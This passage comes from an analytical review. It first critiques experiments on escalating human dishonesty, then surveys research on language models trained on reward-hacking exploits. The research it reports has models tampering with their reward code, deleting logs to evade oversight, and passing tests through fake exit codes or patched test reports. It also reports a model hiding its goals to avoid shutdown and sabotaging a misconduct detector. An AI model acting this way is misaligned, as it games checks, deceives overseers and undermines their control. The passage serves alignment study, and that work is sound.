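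The 29% is probably somewhat too low, because a run starts after the last lower-paid answer and the period before it therefore always ends with one. If a student lies on the first dilemma trial, tells the truth on the second and lies on the remaining 50, the calculation gives her a cheating rate of 50% before the switch. That rate is based on only two answers, and she may have been a near-constant cheat who was honest once. The effect is small for runs that start late, but the earliest run in the pilot started at trial 3.

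In experiment 2, the evidence for a change is weaker. Fifteen of the 78 students met the definition, and their runs began anywhere from trial 1 to trial 87. Two of the statistical tests that compare behaviour before and after the switch cover only nine of the 15, apparently because the other six gave the higher-paid answer from the first trial and so had no earlier behaviour to compare. Those six may have decided to cheat before they started, but they didn't switch during the task. The remaining nine had cheated on 47% of dilemma trials before their runs, compared with 18% among everyone else.

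Some people may be consistently honest or dishonest. *How often do you cheat?*, a study that gave people several different opportunities to cheat, found that some never cheated and others cheated every time. A group of such people would include constant cheaters even if nobody's behaviour changed.

A more convincing analysis would test each person's sequence of answers separately. For example, a student might give 40 dishonest and 12 honest answers on the 52 dilemma trials, with all 12 honest ones in the first half. Randomly shuffling those answers would produce this pattern only about once in 21,000 tries, so researchers could rule out a constant rate of cheating. They would then have to check whether the change was sudden. Someone whose cheating rises smoothly from 10% to nearly 100% also ends on an unbroken run of dishonest answers, and differs from someone who switches suddenly mainly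 in the trials just before that run.

Even a sudden change could have several causes. Students in the pilot saw their total earnings grow after each answer, so they could notice that false answers paid and that nobody objected. Learning a profitable strategy in this way would be closer to gaining a skill than to losing an inhibition. People may also cheat more towards the end because they are running out of chances. Reeck and Ariely describe earlier research that found more cheating at the last opportunity, but this effect could hardly explain runs of cheating that began halfway through.

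### Faster answers

The students in the pilot also answered faster once their runs had begun. Their average response time on dilemma trials fell from 0.66 to 0.39 seconds. In experiment 2, the average across all trials fell from 0.59 to 0.42 seconds among the nine students with data from before and after. Reeck and Ariely infer that these students had stopped deliberating and were giving the profitable answer automatically, which they consider consistent with moral disengagement.

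But people get faster at almost any repeated task, and students had had more practice by the time they switched. The paper compares continuous cheaters with their own earlier answers, but it should also compare them with students who kept judging the dots. If those students sped up as much between trial 20 and trial 70, practice would explain the faster answers. The students had already done 100 unpaid trials, so much of the speedup from practice may have happened before the paid trials, but some could have remained.

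Another reason continuous cheaters would be faster than everyone else is that a student who has decided to answer "right" every time doesn't need to look at the dots. Response times in the pilot fell by similar amounts when "right" was the true answer, as one would expect if these students had stopped judging the patterns. So a student may have made a single, deliberate decision to cheat and still felt as guilty as before.

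*Unraveling the neural basis of repeated moral decisions* supports this reading. The study tracked people's cursor movements, which curve towards the other answer when a choice is difficult. This sign of conflict was related to how consistent people's answers were, not to how often they lied. So someone who always lies should answer as smoothly as someone who always tells the truth.

### Paying to remove the temptation

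After the first paid round, the students in experiment 2 learned that there would be another. They could keep the unequal pay or choose equal pay of 2.5 cents for either answer, which would remove any reason to lie. In this experiment, the higher-paying side had more dots on 60 trials and fewer on 40. With unequal pay, an honest student would earn $3.20 and a constant cheat $5.00, while equal pay would give everyone $2.50.

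More than half of the students (56.4%) chose equal pay, which removed the temptation to cheat but cost them money. Among those who had been fairly honest, 68% chose it, compared with 44% of the fairly dishonest and 33% of the continuous cheaters. This may partly be because an honest student gave up only 70 cents by choosing it, while a continuous cheater who planned to keep cheating gave up $2.50.

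Students who chose equal pay no longer favoured the side that had previously paid more. Those who kept unequal pay became 11 percentage points more biased towards the higher-paying side than in the previous round. Reeck and Ariely suggest that the pause helped some people "snap out of" a disengaged way of deciding. They also point out that students chose their own payment scheme, so the experiment can't show what caused the difference. There was also no group that continued without a pause, and the new pay rule alone would be enough to explain why students who chose equal pay stopped lying.

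The equal-pay round could in principle test for habit, because a student used to answering "left" might keep doing so when it no longer paid more. Someone who always answered "left" would get 60% of trials right. Only five continuous cheaters chose equal pay, and they got 73% right, compared with 90% for the other students who chose it. The difference was not statistically significant, but with five people it could hardly have been, so one or two of them may still have been answering from habit.

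### Showing people their own answers

Between trials in Experiment 3, some of the 79 participants saw their total earnings so far, and the others saw how many times they had answered "left" and "right". Of those who saw their earnings, 45% became continuous cheaters, compared with 10% of those who saw their answer counts (p = 0.001).

Reeck and Ariely take this as evidence that people hold back when their self-interested behaviour is obvious to them. The difference is large, but the study had no comparison group that saw neither figure, so it could also mean that watching the money add up encourages cheating. The count may also have warned participants that their answers looked suspicious. The dots favoured each side on half of the trials, so somebody who sees 40 answers of "left" and 10 of "right" can tell that the record looks wrong to her and perhaps to whoever reads it.

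The continuous cheaters knew they were cheating. They rated their own behaviour as less accurate and less ethical than other participants rated theirs, and they judged a written description of continuous cheating about as harshly as the others did. This is hard to reconcile with the explanation that they excused their cheating to themselves, since a person with a good excuse shouldn't think worse of her own conduct.

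Continuous cheaters expected to feel less ashamed than other participants if they took a ream of paper from work (p = 0.022), which is weak evidence of generalization. However, their other judgements of that theft did not differ from everybody else's, and one such result can easily arise by chance when there are several questions. They may also have been less prone to shame before the experiment began.

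### The three sets of earlier data

The clearest growth in continuous cheating was in an experiment by Sharma and colleagues, in which 89 people did four paid rounds of the dots task. Before each round they played a slot machine, rigged so that 42 of them always won $2.50 and the other 47 always lost $2.50. The number of continuous cheaters rose from 18 in the first round to 31 in the fourth among the losers, and from 8 to 11 among the winners. The losers' runs of continuous cheating also started earlier, at trial 36 on average in the first round and at trial 3 in the fourth.

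This is escalation, but repetition may not be the only cause. The losers were $10 down by the fourth round, so they had a stronger motive to cheat than at the start. Cheating on all 60 dilemma trials in a round, at 4.5 cents each, earned a player an extra $2.70, almost exactly enough to replace the latest loss. The winners cheated over as many rounds without that motive, and few of them changed.

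The penny-jar data are less informative because advisers there could exaggerate by any amount. An adviser who always added £3 would cheat continuously without telling the largest possible lie. Two of the 25 advisers also met the definition in the block where lying would have cost them money, so a few people seem to qualify just because their guesses drifted. More interestingly, many of the same advisers cheated continuously in one block and not in another. Reeck and Ariely suggest that a new pay rule may act as a reset. This agrees with the market game in which sellers lied much less as soon as lying paid less, and is evidence against carry-over.

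Using data from Welsh and colleagues, Reeck and Ariely also estimated how much of the difference in continuous cheating between gradual and abrupt temptations was mediated by excuses. The estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02, which is near zero, to 1.22.

### Retractions and failed replications

Ariely's involvement in the 2025 paper matters because other research he has published has had problems. In 2012, he, Francesca Gino and three colleagues reported that people are more honest if they sign a declaration at the top of a form instead of at the bottom. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) tested this in six new studies with 5,794 people, including a close repeat of one original experiment with 1,235, and found no effect. All five original authors co-wrote the 2020 paper, which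 also noted that the two groups in the 2012 field study had differed by about 15,000 miles of driving before the study began.

The journal later retracted the 2012 paper over concerns about fabricated data, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted* (2026). Fountain reported for NPR that the mileage data came from an insurance company Ariely had partnered with. An investigation found no evidence that Ariely fabricated data but criticized him for failing to vet findings and keep proper records, according to a summary on the website Ethical Psychology.

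In September 2026, another journal retracted Ariely's 2002 paper on deadlines and procrastination. *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2026), by the three researchers behind the blog Data Colada, had presented evidence of fraud in the 2002 paper's data. In *An Update* (2026), Ariely acknowledged "serious anomalies" and wrote that neither his records nor his memory could explain them.

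Campus Reform's *Harvard University counter-sues professor who allegedly falsified data* reports that Data Colada's researchers concluded that at least four of Gino's papers contained fraud. Gino denies ever falsifying or fabricating data. Harvard stripped her of tenure, and a federal judge ruled against her in a lawsuit over that decision, according to Chen's *Federal Judge Sides With Harvard, Ends Francesca Gino's Tenure Lawsuit* (2026).

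An experiment on moral reminders also failed to replicate. In 2008, Nina Mazar, On Amir and Ariely reported that people who had just listed the Ten Commandments claimed to have solved 1.45 fewer problems on average than people who had listed books. The Association for Psychological Science's *Replication Project Investigates Effect of Moral Reminders on Cheating Behavior* reports that when 19 laboratories repeated the experiment with 4,674 people, those who listed the commandments claimed 0.11 more. This removes one piece of evidence that people limit their cheating to protect their self-image, but it doesn't refute that explanation.

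The wider literature has problems too. Bartoš (2024), in *The untrustworthy evidence in dishonesty research*, analyzed 286 test results from 99 articles and estimated that only about 38% of the significant ones would be significant again if the studies were repeated exactly. He stresses that the estimate applies to the articles as a group, not to any single one, and that large samples and very small p-values are signs of a more reliable result.

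None of these findings shows a fault in the data of an escalation experiment. But Ariely co-authored two of the studies that found growing dishonesty, the continuous-cheating paper and the penny-jar study, although the 2025 paper describes the earlier data it reanalyzed as the work of "other research teams". Gino co-authored the experiments that found growing tolerance of dishonesty, in which observers overlooked slowly rising estimates. Neither co-authored the rising-pay experiments by Welsh and colleagues, the bribery games, the market game with sellers and buyers or the die-roll studies.

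The London team probably collected and analyzed the data for the penny-jar study by Garrett and colleagues. Three of the four authors, including the first and senior authors, worked at University College London, where the participants were recruited, while Ariely was at Duke University. The doubts about his other data are therefore less relevant to this study.

The continuous-cheating paper is more exposed to doubts about Ariely's work, since he is one of only two authors. He and his colleagues first outlined its pilot in 2008, long before the paper was published. Reeck and Ariely have posted the data and analysis code for their own three experiments, so other researchers can check the records and test whether individual students switched to constant cheating.

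## Language models trained on minor exploits first

Several groups have trained language models on minor exploits and then tested them for serious ones, usually finding more than before the training. All the models were tested for serious exploits whatever they had done earlier, unlike the players in the bribery games. It is harder to tell whether progressing in small steps mattered, because a model that has gone through several steps has also had more training in exploits.

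### From flattery to tampering with the reward

In the 2024 experiment in *Sycophancy to subterfuge*, Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train a model on a curriculum of tasks with increasingly serious exploits. At first, the model could score well by echoing the user's political views. Later, it could alter a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. In the last task, the researchers gave the model access to a version of its own code, including the part that set its reward, but they never trained it on this task.

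The model rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%, and hid the change in seven of them. A model trained only to be helpful made no attempt in 100,000 trials. At the first model's rate, it would have made about 137 attempts, so luck doesn't explain the difference.

The conditions favoured tampering, because Anthropic deliberately rewarded dishonesty, told the model that it was in training and gave it a private scratchpad for planning. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* nonetheless calls the result direct evidence that flawed graders can train a "reusable exploitative relationship to the reward channel itself". That description is strong, given that tampering was absent from more than 99.8% of trials.

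But even a low rate of tampering can matter in reinforcement learning, which can only reward exploits the model has tried. At a rate of 0.14%, a thousand attempts would have about a 75% chance of including at least one case of tampering. At 0.003%, roughly the highest rate consistent with zero cases in 100,000 trials, the chance would be only about 3%. If training rewarded tampering, a model with the higher rate would be far more likely to learn it. Early exploits could therefore lead to later ones just by making the model try them sooner, without weakening any inhibition.

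Anthropic also tried to remove the tampering with further training. Training the model to be helpful, honest and harmless did not significantly change how often it tampered. Training it specifically to stop flattering users reduced tampering substantially, but it still tampered more than a model that had never been trained on the curriculum.

This is a partial test of carry-over, since the researchers reversed the incentive that had produced the first exploit. Training against flattery also reduced tampering, which it didn't target, so good behaviour generalized to some extent too. However, it didn't address what the model had learned in the checklist stage, which may explain the tampering that remained.

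Training on exploits increased tampering relative to the helpful-only model, but this comparison doesn't show whether the order of the stages mattered. A model given the same amount of training on checklists alone might have tampered just as often, since falsifying a record of one's work is close to falsifying a score.

### Minor harm in training and serious harm in the test

In a later experiment, researchers varied how much harm an exploit did while keeping the form of the task the same. They used OpenAI's o3 model to generate 8,993 tasks. Each is a single prompt that gives a model a job, lists the commands it can use and explains exactly how its reward is calculated. It also makes clear that the exploit is unethical and forbidden.

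In one task, the model flies a drone through a warehouse after a fire and earns a point for every hot spot the camera records. No hot spots remain, but the drone carries a small torch and there is spilled ethanol beside some pallets, so the model can earn points by starting a new fire. It loses 100 points if the flight log shows that it used the torch, but it has a command that deletes log entries.

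The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on about 750 minor-harm tasks. For each task, they trained it to reproduce a written response that earned the highest possible reward. These responses used an exploit when it worked and were honest when honesty earned the most reward. A minor harm might be a misleading weather forecast that leaves someone in the rain for 20 minutes. In the serious-harm tasks used for testing, an exploit might involve forging an eviction notice.

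When some of the training tasks had oversight to evade, the model's rate of successful exploits on serious-harm tasks with oversight rose from 28% to 78%. When none of them did, the rate rose from 23% to 50%, so the model got better at evading oversight without having seen an example of it. Both starting rates come from the same model before this training, and with about 300 exploitable tasks in each test, the five-point gap between them could easily be due to chance. For the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, the rate rose less in the first case and did not change significantly in the second.

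Because a language model had written both the tasks and the code that scored them, independent contractors checked a random sample of 50. Of the 25 exploitable tasks, 22 worked as intended, but only 16 of the 25 tasks in which exploits were supposed to fail did. Errors in 12% of the exploitable tasks could not produce a rise of 50 points. The contractors also rated harm on a scale from 1 to 5. Tasks meant to be very minor averaged 2.2 and tasks meant to be very serious averaged 4.1, a narrower gap than planned.

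Practice with the unusual format probably didn't cause the increase either. When the researchers trained GPT-4.1 mini only on tasks without a workable exploit, it exploited less than the reference models.

The results are good evidence that training on minor exploits can generalize to more harmful ones, but weaker evidence that it creates a general disposition to break rules. Every example showed the model how to get the highest stated reward, and most of the results fit a model that had learned to do this regardless of harm. The researchers report that the trained models did not misbehave everywhere, as would be expected if their character had become worse in general. This fits a learned skill better than a lost inhibition, although it relies on the tasks that the contractors found less reliable.

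The training also did not escalate in steps, because it used only minor exploits. To find out whether starting small matters, the researchers would have needed to train another model on serious exploits from the beginning. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Pro and o4-mini did not have this fine-tuning but still exploited more than half of the serious-harm tasks with oversight, so starting small in this way was not necessary. However, their developers may have rewarded other exploits during ordinary training. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 exploited fewer than 10% of these tasks, perhaps partly because they recognised them as tests.

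### Harmless examples and wider misconduct

The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 had seen examples of minor harm, but Taylor and colleagues excluded such examples in *School of Reward Hacks* (2025). They fine-tuned models on more than a thousand examples of gaming a grader on small tasks, such as writing a poem or a simple function. Puri and Prakash (2026) note in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* that Taylor and colleagues explicitly filtered out harmful behaviour, yet GPT-4.1 still became broadly misaligned.

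Reward hacking spread more reliably than other misconduct. Yudelson and Ivanov (2026) report in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* that the trained models also gamed unfamiliar tasks, including more realistic ones and ones that called for worse exploits, but only some of the models became misaligned in other ways.

The examples contained no harmful acts, so the models can't have copied harmful acts from them. This supports the idea that models associate cheating with other bad behaviour. But the models were imitating prepared examples and had not been rewarded for their own cheating. The experiment therefore tests what a model infers from the content of its training data, not the effect of practising cheating.

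Other fine-tuning experiments suggest that this kind of spread is far from universal. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested 12 open-source models for emergent misalignment, the broad misconduct that can follow training on a narrow task such as writing insecure code. Only 2 of them showed it consistently, and larger models were more susceptible. It appeared late, when the models had nearly finished learning the narrow task, and stopping training earlier prevented it while keeping an average of 93% of task performance.

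The delay is some evidence against the claim that every exploit makes a model's disposition worse. For much of the training, updates improved the narrow skill without measurably changing conduct elsewhere. Those updates may have had an effect too small to detect, or broad misconduct may begin only after the model has learned most of the narrow task. The delay also makes it harder to test for a slippery slope. If a stepwise curriculum involves more training in total, the extra training alone could produce more misconduct at the end.

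### Imitation and reinforcement

Imitation trains a model to produce someone else's text, even text it would almost never have written itself, whereas reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to repeat its own successful attempts. The practice claim is about reinforcement, so experiments on imitation can support it only if the two kinds of training have similar effects.

The 2024 post *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks* reports experiments of both kinds on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The training tasks rewarded exploits already seen in real models, such as telling users what they want to hear. The test tasks allowed more serious exploits. In one, the model chose which emails its user should read and could hide one that accused the model of wrongdoing.

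To test reinforcement, the researchers had the model write five answers to each training question and fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring one. After 15 rounds, it exploited the test tasks 2.6 times as often as before, an increase of 1 to 19 percentage points depending on the task. It also reasoned more often about how its answers would be evaluated. To test imitation, the researchers used high-scoring answers written by GPT-4, either as fine-tuning examples or as examples in the prompt. Exploits became 1.3 to 2 times as common as in the best comparison condition.

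Reinforcement appears to have had the larger effect, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The imitation experiments included questions where honesty was the best strategy, and some of their comparison models were given honest examples. The reinforcement method was also only a simple one, because it copies the best answers without making the bad ones less likely.

Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), as summarized by Puri and Prakash, offer a closer comparison. They found that reinforcement learning produced stronger misalignment than fine-tuning on matched samples, and that plausibly harmless reward signals were enough to cause misalignment. But the reinforcement learning needed a short warm-up first, because the model initially rarely did anything that earned the reward.

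*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, 2026) also reports that a misaligned teacher model passed on more misconduct through on-policy distillation than through ordinary imitation. In on-policy distillation, the student model learns from its own text: it writes answers, and the teacher guides how it should change them. This isn't quite the same as rewarding an exploit, because the teacher gives far more detailed guidance than a single score.

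OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* includes an experiment that trained reasoning models using only a score, which rewarded inaccurate answers. Misalignment appeared in many domains and was considerably stronger in models previously trained only to be helpful than in models that had also had safety training. The researchers suggest that the starting model may matter more in reinforcement learning because the training rewards behaviour the model itself produces. If so, rewarding the same exploit could affect two models differently, depending on how they behaved beforehand.

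Imitation and reinforcement can also work together. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle of combining given numbers to reach a target. A model could solve the puzzle or rewrite the file that checked the answer. Only two of eight models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone.

The researchers then fine-tuned the other models on about 15,600 solutions from o4-mini, of which about 1.2% were cheats that had passed the check. The models still rarely cheated after this stage. Several began to cheat during the reinforcement learning that followed, and Qwen2.5-7B ended up cheating on 96% of puzzles. Llama 3.1 8B never did. The few cheats in the fine-tuning data therefore had little immediate effect, but they determined what reinforcement learning could amplify.

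The fine-tuning also taught the models how to approach the puzzle, so it might have changed them in other ways. Khalifa and colleagues addressed this in three smaller models by keeping the number of examples at 2,000 and replacing honest solutions with cheats. With 10% or 20% cheats, the models began cheating sooner in the later training than with 5%, and in two of them cheating also reached a higher level. Because the amount of fine-tuning was the same, the share of cheats must have made the difference.

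This is the best-controlled evidence here that early exposure to an exploit affects later behaviour. But the early and late exploits were equally serious, and the early ones were examples to copy. How Qwen2.5-7B cheated also suggests that it had learned a specific skill. It almost always rewrote the checking file, while a smaller model that had discovered cheating on its own changed the target number. The two models also differ in other ways, so the examples may not be the only reason for the difference.

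### Exploits that spread only to other exploits

Yudelson and Ivanov found the clearest case of reward hacking without wider misconduct. They used reinforcement learning to train two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on varied coding tasks with loopholes, without telling the models about the loopholes. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, and in one environment it replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success.

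Both models also exploited some unfamiliar tasks more often than before. In one of these tasks, a model could speed up a calculation by using more processors than it was allowed. The trained model cheated more often on this task as training went on, mostly by computing the results before the timer began. On other tasks, the models tried one trick and gave up. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models had learned a set of tricks and a mild tendency to use them.

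The models showed almost no misconduct in tests for sabotage, cooperation with malicious users and similar behavior. The exception was Kimi, which sometimes interfered with a monitoring system, but it had done that before training too. Both models were capable of broader misalignment, since they developed it when the researchers fine-tuned them on written examples. Imitation and reinforcement therefore led to different results in the same models, although the training material also differed.

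They also tried to make the exploits feel as transgressive as possible by adding a prompt, midway through training, that told the model reward hacking was unsafe, unacceptable and a sign of a broken model. Cheating dropped for a while and then recovered, because it was still rewarded. After about 50 more training steps, results on the tests for broader misconduct had hardly changed. If practice at breaking an explicit rule damages a model's general disposition, one would expect the damage to show up in this experiment.

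The result has limits. The models had already learned to cheat before the prompt appeared, and their reasoning never mentioned the prompt, so they may have learned to ignore it. Almost all the training tasks involved software. Yudelson and Ivanov also acknowledge that the training may have been too weak or too short.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, got the opposite result with Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, which it could pass only by cheating, and included hints in the prompt about how to cheat. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it did so almost every time by the end of the 24 training steps. As cheating increased, misconduct also increased in tests where the model could blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system or frame a colleague for a legal violation.

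Runs that never learned to cheat showed no such rise. The researchers didn't choose which runs would discover cheating, so this comparison alone could be misleading, but models trained on a repaired version of the tasks were also less misaligned. When the prompt said the exploits were acceptable (inoculation prompting), misconduct stayed close to the level in models that had never learned to cheat.

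The hints may explain part of the disagreement. A model told about a set of forbidden tricks might learn that it is the kind of model that uses them, while one that discovers many separate tricks might learn each as a way to solve a particular problem. Yudelson and Ivanov consider something like this possible but say it is hard to distinguish from insufficient training. Differences between the models may matter too. In an earlier replication by the UK's AI Security Institute, which they discuss, reward hacking was consistent but wider misconduct varied across models and runs.

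Selective publication may have made such spread look more common than it is, as in research on human dishonesty. A commenter on Yudelson and Ivanov's post reports that several private attempts to produce broad misalignment by rewarding exploits failed and went unpublished. This is hearsay, and readers can't judge from it how good the experiments were.

### Testing whether the order matters

None of these results shows that a model becomes worse because it moved from small exploits to large ones. Jose and Stastny, for example, kept the same kind of exploit throughout. Misconduct rose with the rate of cheating, which would happen whether or not small exploits lead to larger ones.

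Two other studies come closer. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes experiments in which models learned to exploit four kinds of loophole. One let them overstate how many of their answers were right because audits were rare, and another let them edit a score directly. Models that had learned one exploit generally discovered others more quickly. Escalation would look like this at first, but the four exploits were not ordered from minor to serious. The result also leaves open whether the same amount of honest training on similar tasks would have sped up discovery too, by making the models more capable.

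*SimHack* (2026) tested order more directly. It compared eight orderings of training prompts, including four designed to delay reward hacking by using a simulator that predicts when hacking will begin. Hacking started later with those four orderings in real reinforcement learning, so the order of tasks can affect when a model begins to cheat. Comparing starting times doesn't show whether minor exploits make serious ones more likely.

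A direct test of whether training on minor exploits leads to serious ones would need groups of models that differ only in their earlier training on minor exploits. One possible design, shown below, tests every group afterwards on the same serious exploits.

| Group | First 500 tasks | Next 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual | Minor exploits | Moderate exploits |
| Mixed | Minor and moderate exploits in random order | The rest of the same tasks in random order |
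| Abrupt | Honest tasks | Moderate exploits |
| Honest | Honest tasks | Honest tasks |

The gradual and mixed groups see exactly the same tasks, so a difference between them must come from the order. Comparing the gradual and abrupt groups shows whether earlier minor exploits have an added effect when the total amount of training is equal, much as in the rising-pay experiments with students. If the gradual and mixed groups did equally badly and the abrupt group did better, the difference would come from the number of exploits rather than their gradual escalation.

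Each group would need several training runs because results vary between runs. The misalignment scores of Jose and Stastny's five ordinary cheating runs, for instance, ranged from 0.25 to 0.36. With three runs per group, a two-sided permutation test would give a p-value of 0.1 even if the groups' scores didn't overlap. With four runs per group, the p-value would be about 0.03.

Reinforcement learning adds a further difficulty because researchers control the tasks but not how often the model cheats. A model that starts with moderate exploits may rarely find them, and so be rewarded for cheating less often than a model trained on minor exploits first. The two groups would then differ in the number of rewarded exploits as well as their order. Researchers could avoid this by collecting exploits the model produced itself, then training fresh copies of the model on equal numbers of them in different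 orders.

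## Reward hacking and wider misconduct in Anthropic's 2025 training experiment

Researchers can separate the effect of repeating an exploit from the effect of what it implies by rewarding the same exploit as a forbidden act in one training run and as a permitted act in another. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues did this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which Anthropic and Redwood Research published in November 2025. Their model learned to cheat on coding tasks, and then it lied about its goals and sabotaged safety research. When the researchers told it during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated almost all the time but behaved far better in other situations.

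### Teaching a model to cheat

MacDiarmid and colleagues first gave their model information about exploits it could try. The model had been through pre-training but not post-training. In one version, they trained it further on synthetic documents, artificial texts in the style of pre-training data, some of which described ways to cheat on programming tests. According to Jose and Stastny, such documents could make up no more than 1% of the mixture, because a larger share would make the model misaligned before it had cheated at all. In the other version, the researchers put hints about the exploits in the prompt.

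One exploit was to end the program with the exit code for success before any tests ran. Another was to return an object that counts as equal to anything, so every comparison with the correct answer succeeds. The model could also add a file that changed the test report to show failures as passes.

The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning on real programming tasks from Anthropic's production training, choosing tasks where these exploits worked. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that nobody had trained or instructed the model to deceive.

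### Misconduct outside the training tasks

MacDiarmid and colleagues tested the model for misconduct that the training had not rewarded. In one test, they asked about its goals and examined both its private reasoning and its answer. In about half of the responses, the model reasoned about how to appear aligned while hiding other aims. The Decoder describes a response in which the model reasoned that its real objective was to hack Anthropic's servers and that admitting this would lead to a shutdown. It then told the user that it wanted to help people.

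In another test, the model worked as a coding agent on the study's own software. When the researchers asked for help with a tool for detecting misconduct, the model tried to sabotage the work about 12% of the time, such as by writing a deliberately weak tool. Misconduct also rose in all the tests that gave the model a chance to cooperate with imaginary attackers, frame a colleague or disrupt a monitoring system.

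These results are evidence of generalization, but some of the tests resemble the training more than others. Building a detection tool is a coding task, and a model that has learned to defeat graders might weaken such a tool without having a general tendency to deceive. Lying about its goals is much less like passing a programming test. But a model can write about a plan to hack servers without trying to carry it out, and it can produce a villain's thoughts without having a lasting aim.

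### When the misconduct appeared

Misconduct rose sharply on all the tests at the point in training when the model learned to cheat. The practice claim suggests a slow build-up, but it could still fit this sharp rise because the cheating itself also becomes common quickly. Once a few exploits succeed, training makes them more common, so more succeed, and the model can go from almost never cheating to almost always cheating within a few updates.

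Suppose a model makes 100 attempts per training step and cheats in one attempt out of a thousand for the first 50 steps. Its cheating rate then rises to 5%, 30%, 80% and 100% over the next four steps and stays at 100% for the remaining 46. It would commit about 5 exploits in the first period, 215 in the second and 4,600 in the third. If every rewarded exploit did equal damage, 95% of the damage would come in the third period, when the model was already cheating in every attempt, and misconduct would keep climbing until the end of training.

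Jose and Stastny got a different result with Llama 3.3 70B. In one set of runs, nearly every model was cheating after 10 to 15 of the 24 training steps. Once cheating reached about 100%, misconduct stayed flat, even though the grader kept rewarding the exploits.

They explain this by the training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each attempt with other attempts at the same task. If two attempts out of eight pass by cheating, and a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, the average score is 0.25. The cheating attempts score 0.75 above average and the failures 0.25 below, so the update makes cheating more likely. If all eight pass by cheating, every attempt scores exactly the average, and the update leaves the model almost unchanged.

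The practice claim therefore needs amending, at least for this kind of training. The cumulative effect on a model's disposition could depend on how much the updates change the model rather than on the number of rewarded exploits. The thousandth exploit may not harm that disposition if the model would have committed it anyway.

Some of the relevant change may also happen before a model visibly cheats. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) tracked a warning measure on a fixed set of coding problems that allow hacking. The measure began to rise about 40 steps before hacking did, and about 45 steps before the model's answers to questions unrelated to coding became more misaligned. Across saved copies of the model, the measure accounted for 77% of the variation in this misalignment, but two quantities that both rise during training will correlate even if neither affects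 the other. The order in which they rose is better evidence, though it doesn't show that one caused the other.

### What safety training left behind

MacDiarmid and colleagues next tried to repair the model with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard form of safety training that rewards responses people prefer. They used prompts that resembled ordinary chats. Afterwards the model behaved well in conversation but was still misaligned in programming tasks, so a developer who tested it only by chatting would have missed the problem. Safety training on a wider range of tasks worked better, as did preventing the model from cheating in the first place.

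In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in models trained by imitation. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which made the models broadly misaligned, and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat. The models could then pass the standard tests. But misconduct returned when a prompt asked for the answer as Python code, even on questions unrelated to programming.

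Mixing good and bad examples from the start didn't prevent this either. GPT-4o trained on 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary chat gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but this rose to 25% when the questions used the coding format. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user mentioned being bored on a road trip.

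So training can spread misconduct to new kinds of act while confining it to familiar situations. *RL creates split personas* similarly argues that a rewarded hack teaches both a conditional lesson and a general one, and that the conditional lesson lasts longer. This is a problem for the practice claim if "a general disposition" means a tendency that appears everywhere. The objection matters less for a coding assistant, which spends most of its time in the situations where the misconduct persists.

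### Permission to cheat

The inoculation experiment changed only a line or so of the model's training instructions. In some versions, MacDiarmid and colleagues told the model that cheating was acceptable or even asked it to cheat, saying this would help developers find flaws in their tasks. The tasks and rewards stayed the same. The model ended up cheating in more than 99% of attempts, but wider misconduct fell by 75% to 90%. For example, if an uninoculated model misbehaved in 40% of tests, an inoculated one would misbehave in 4% to 10%.

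Strict warnings against cheating had the opposite effect. The Decoder reports that models trained with these warnings showed far more misconduct than models the researchers had encouraged to cheat.

Skill and habit can't fully explain the wider misconduct, because permission reduced it, and repetition alone should have had the same effect with or without permission. Similarly, lies told for a partner in the penny-jar follow-up didn't grow significantly with repetition. The remaining 10% to 25% of the misconduct could be an effect of repetition, or the model may not have fully accepted the permission.

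However, the result does not rule out every version of the practice claim, because permission may change how much the model learns from each exploit.

### How permission could shrink the updates

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) propose in *Inoculation Prompting* that instructing a model to behave in some way makes that behaviour less surprising to it, so training changes the model less and the change generalises less.

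The difference is easiest to see in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of cheating divided by the chance of not cheating. Suppose a model initially cheats in 1% of attempts and ends at 99%. Its log-odds rise from −4.6 to 4.6, a change of 9.2. If permission raises the starting rate to 90%, reaching the same 99% takes a change of only 2.4, from 2.2 to 4.6, which is about a quarter as much.

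This could also explain the effect of strict warnings. If a model obeys a warning at first, training has to change it more before it cheats constantly. A defender of the practice claim could therefore say that rewarded exploits always damage a model's disposition in proportion to how much they change it, and that permission only reduces the damage by making the change smaller.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence for this account in another paper, *Inoculation Prompting*. They fine-tuned models on four kinds of flawed data, including programs written only to pass a single visible test. When the training prompts included an instruction to write such programs, the models cheated less at test time, when the instruction was gone. Although every training example was a hack, two of the four instructions they tried left Qwen 2 7B writing more correct programs than before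 training. In most cases they examined, instructions that elicited more of the bad behaviour before training also protected better against learning it, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90.

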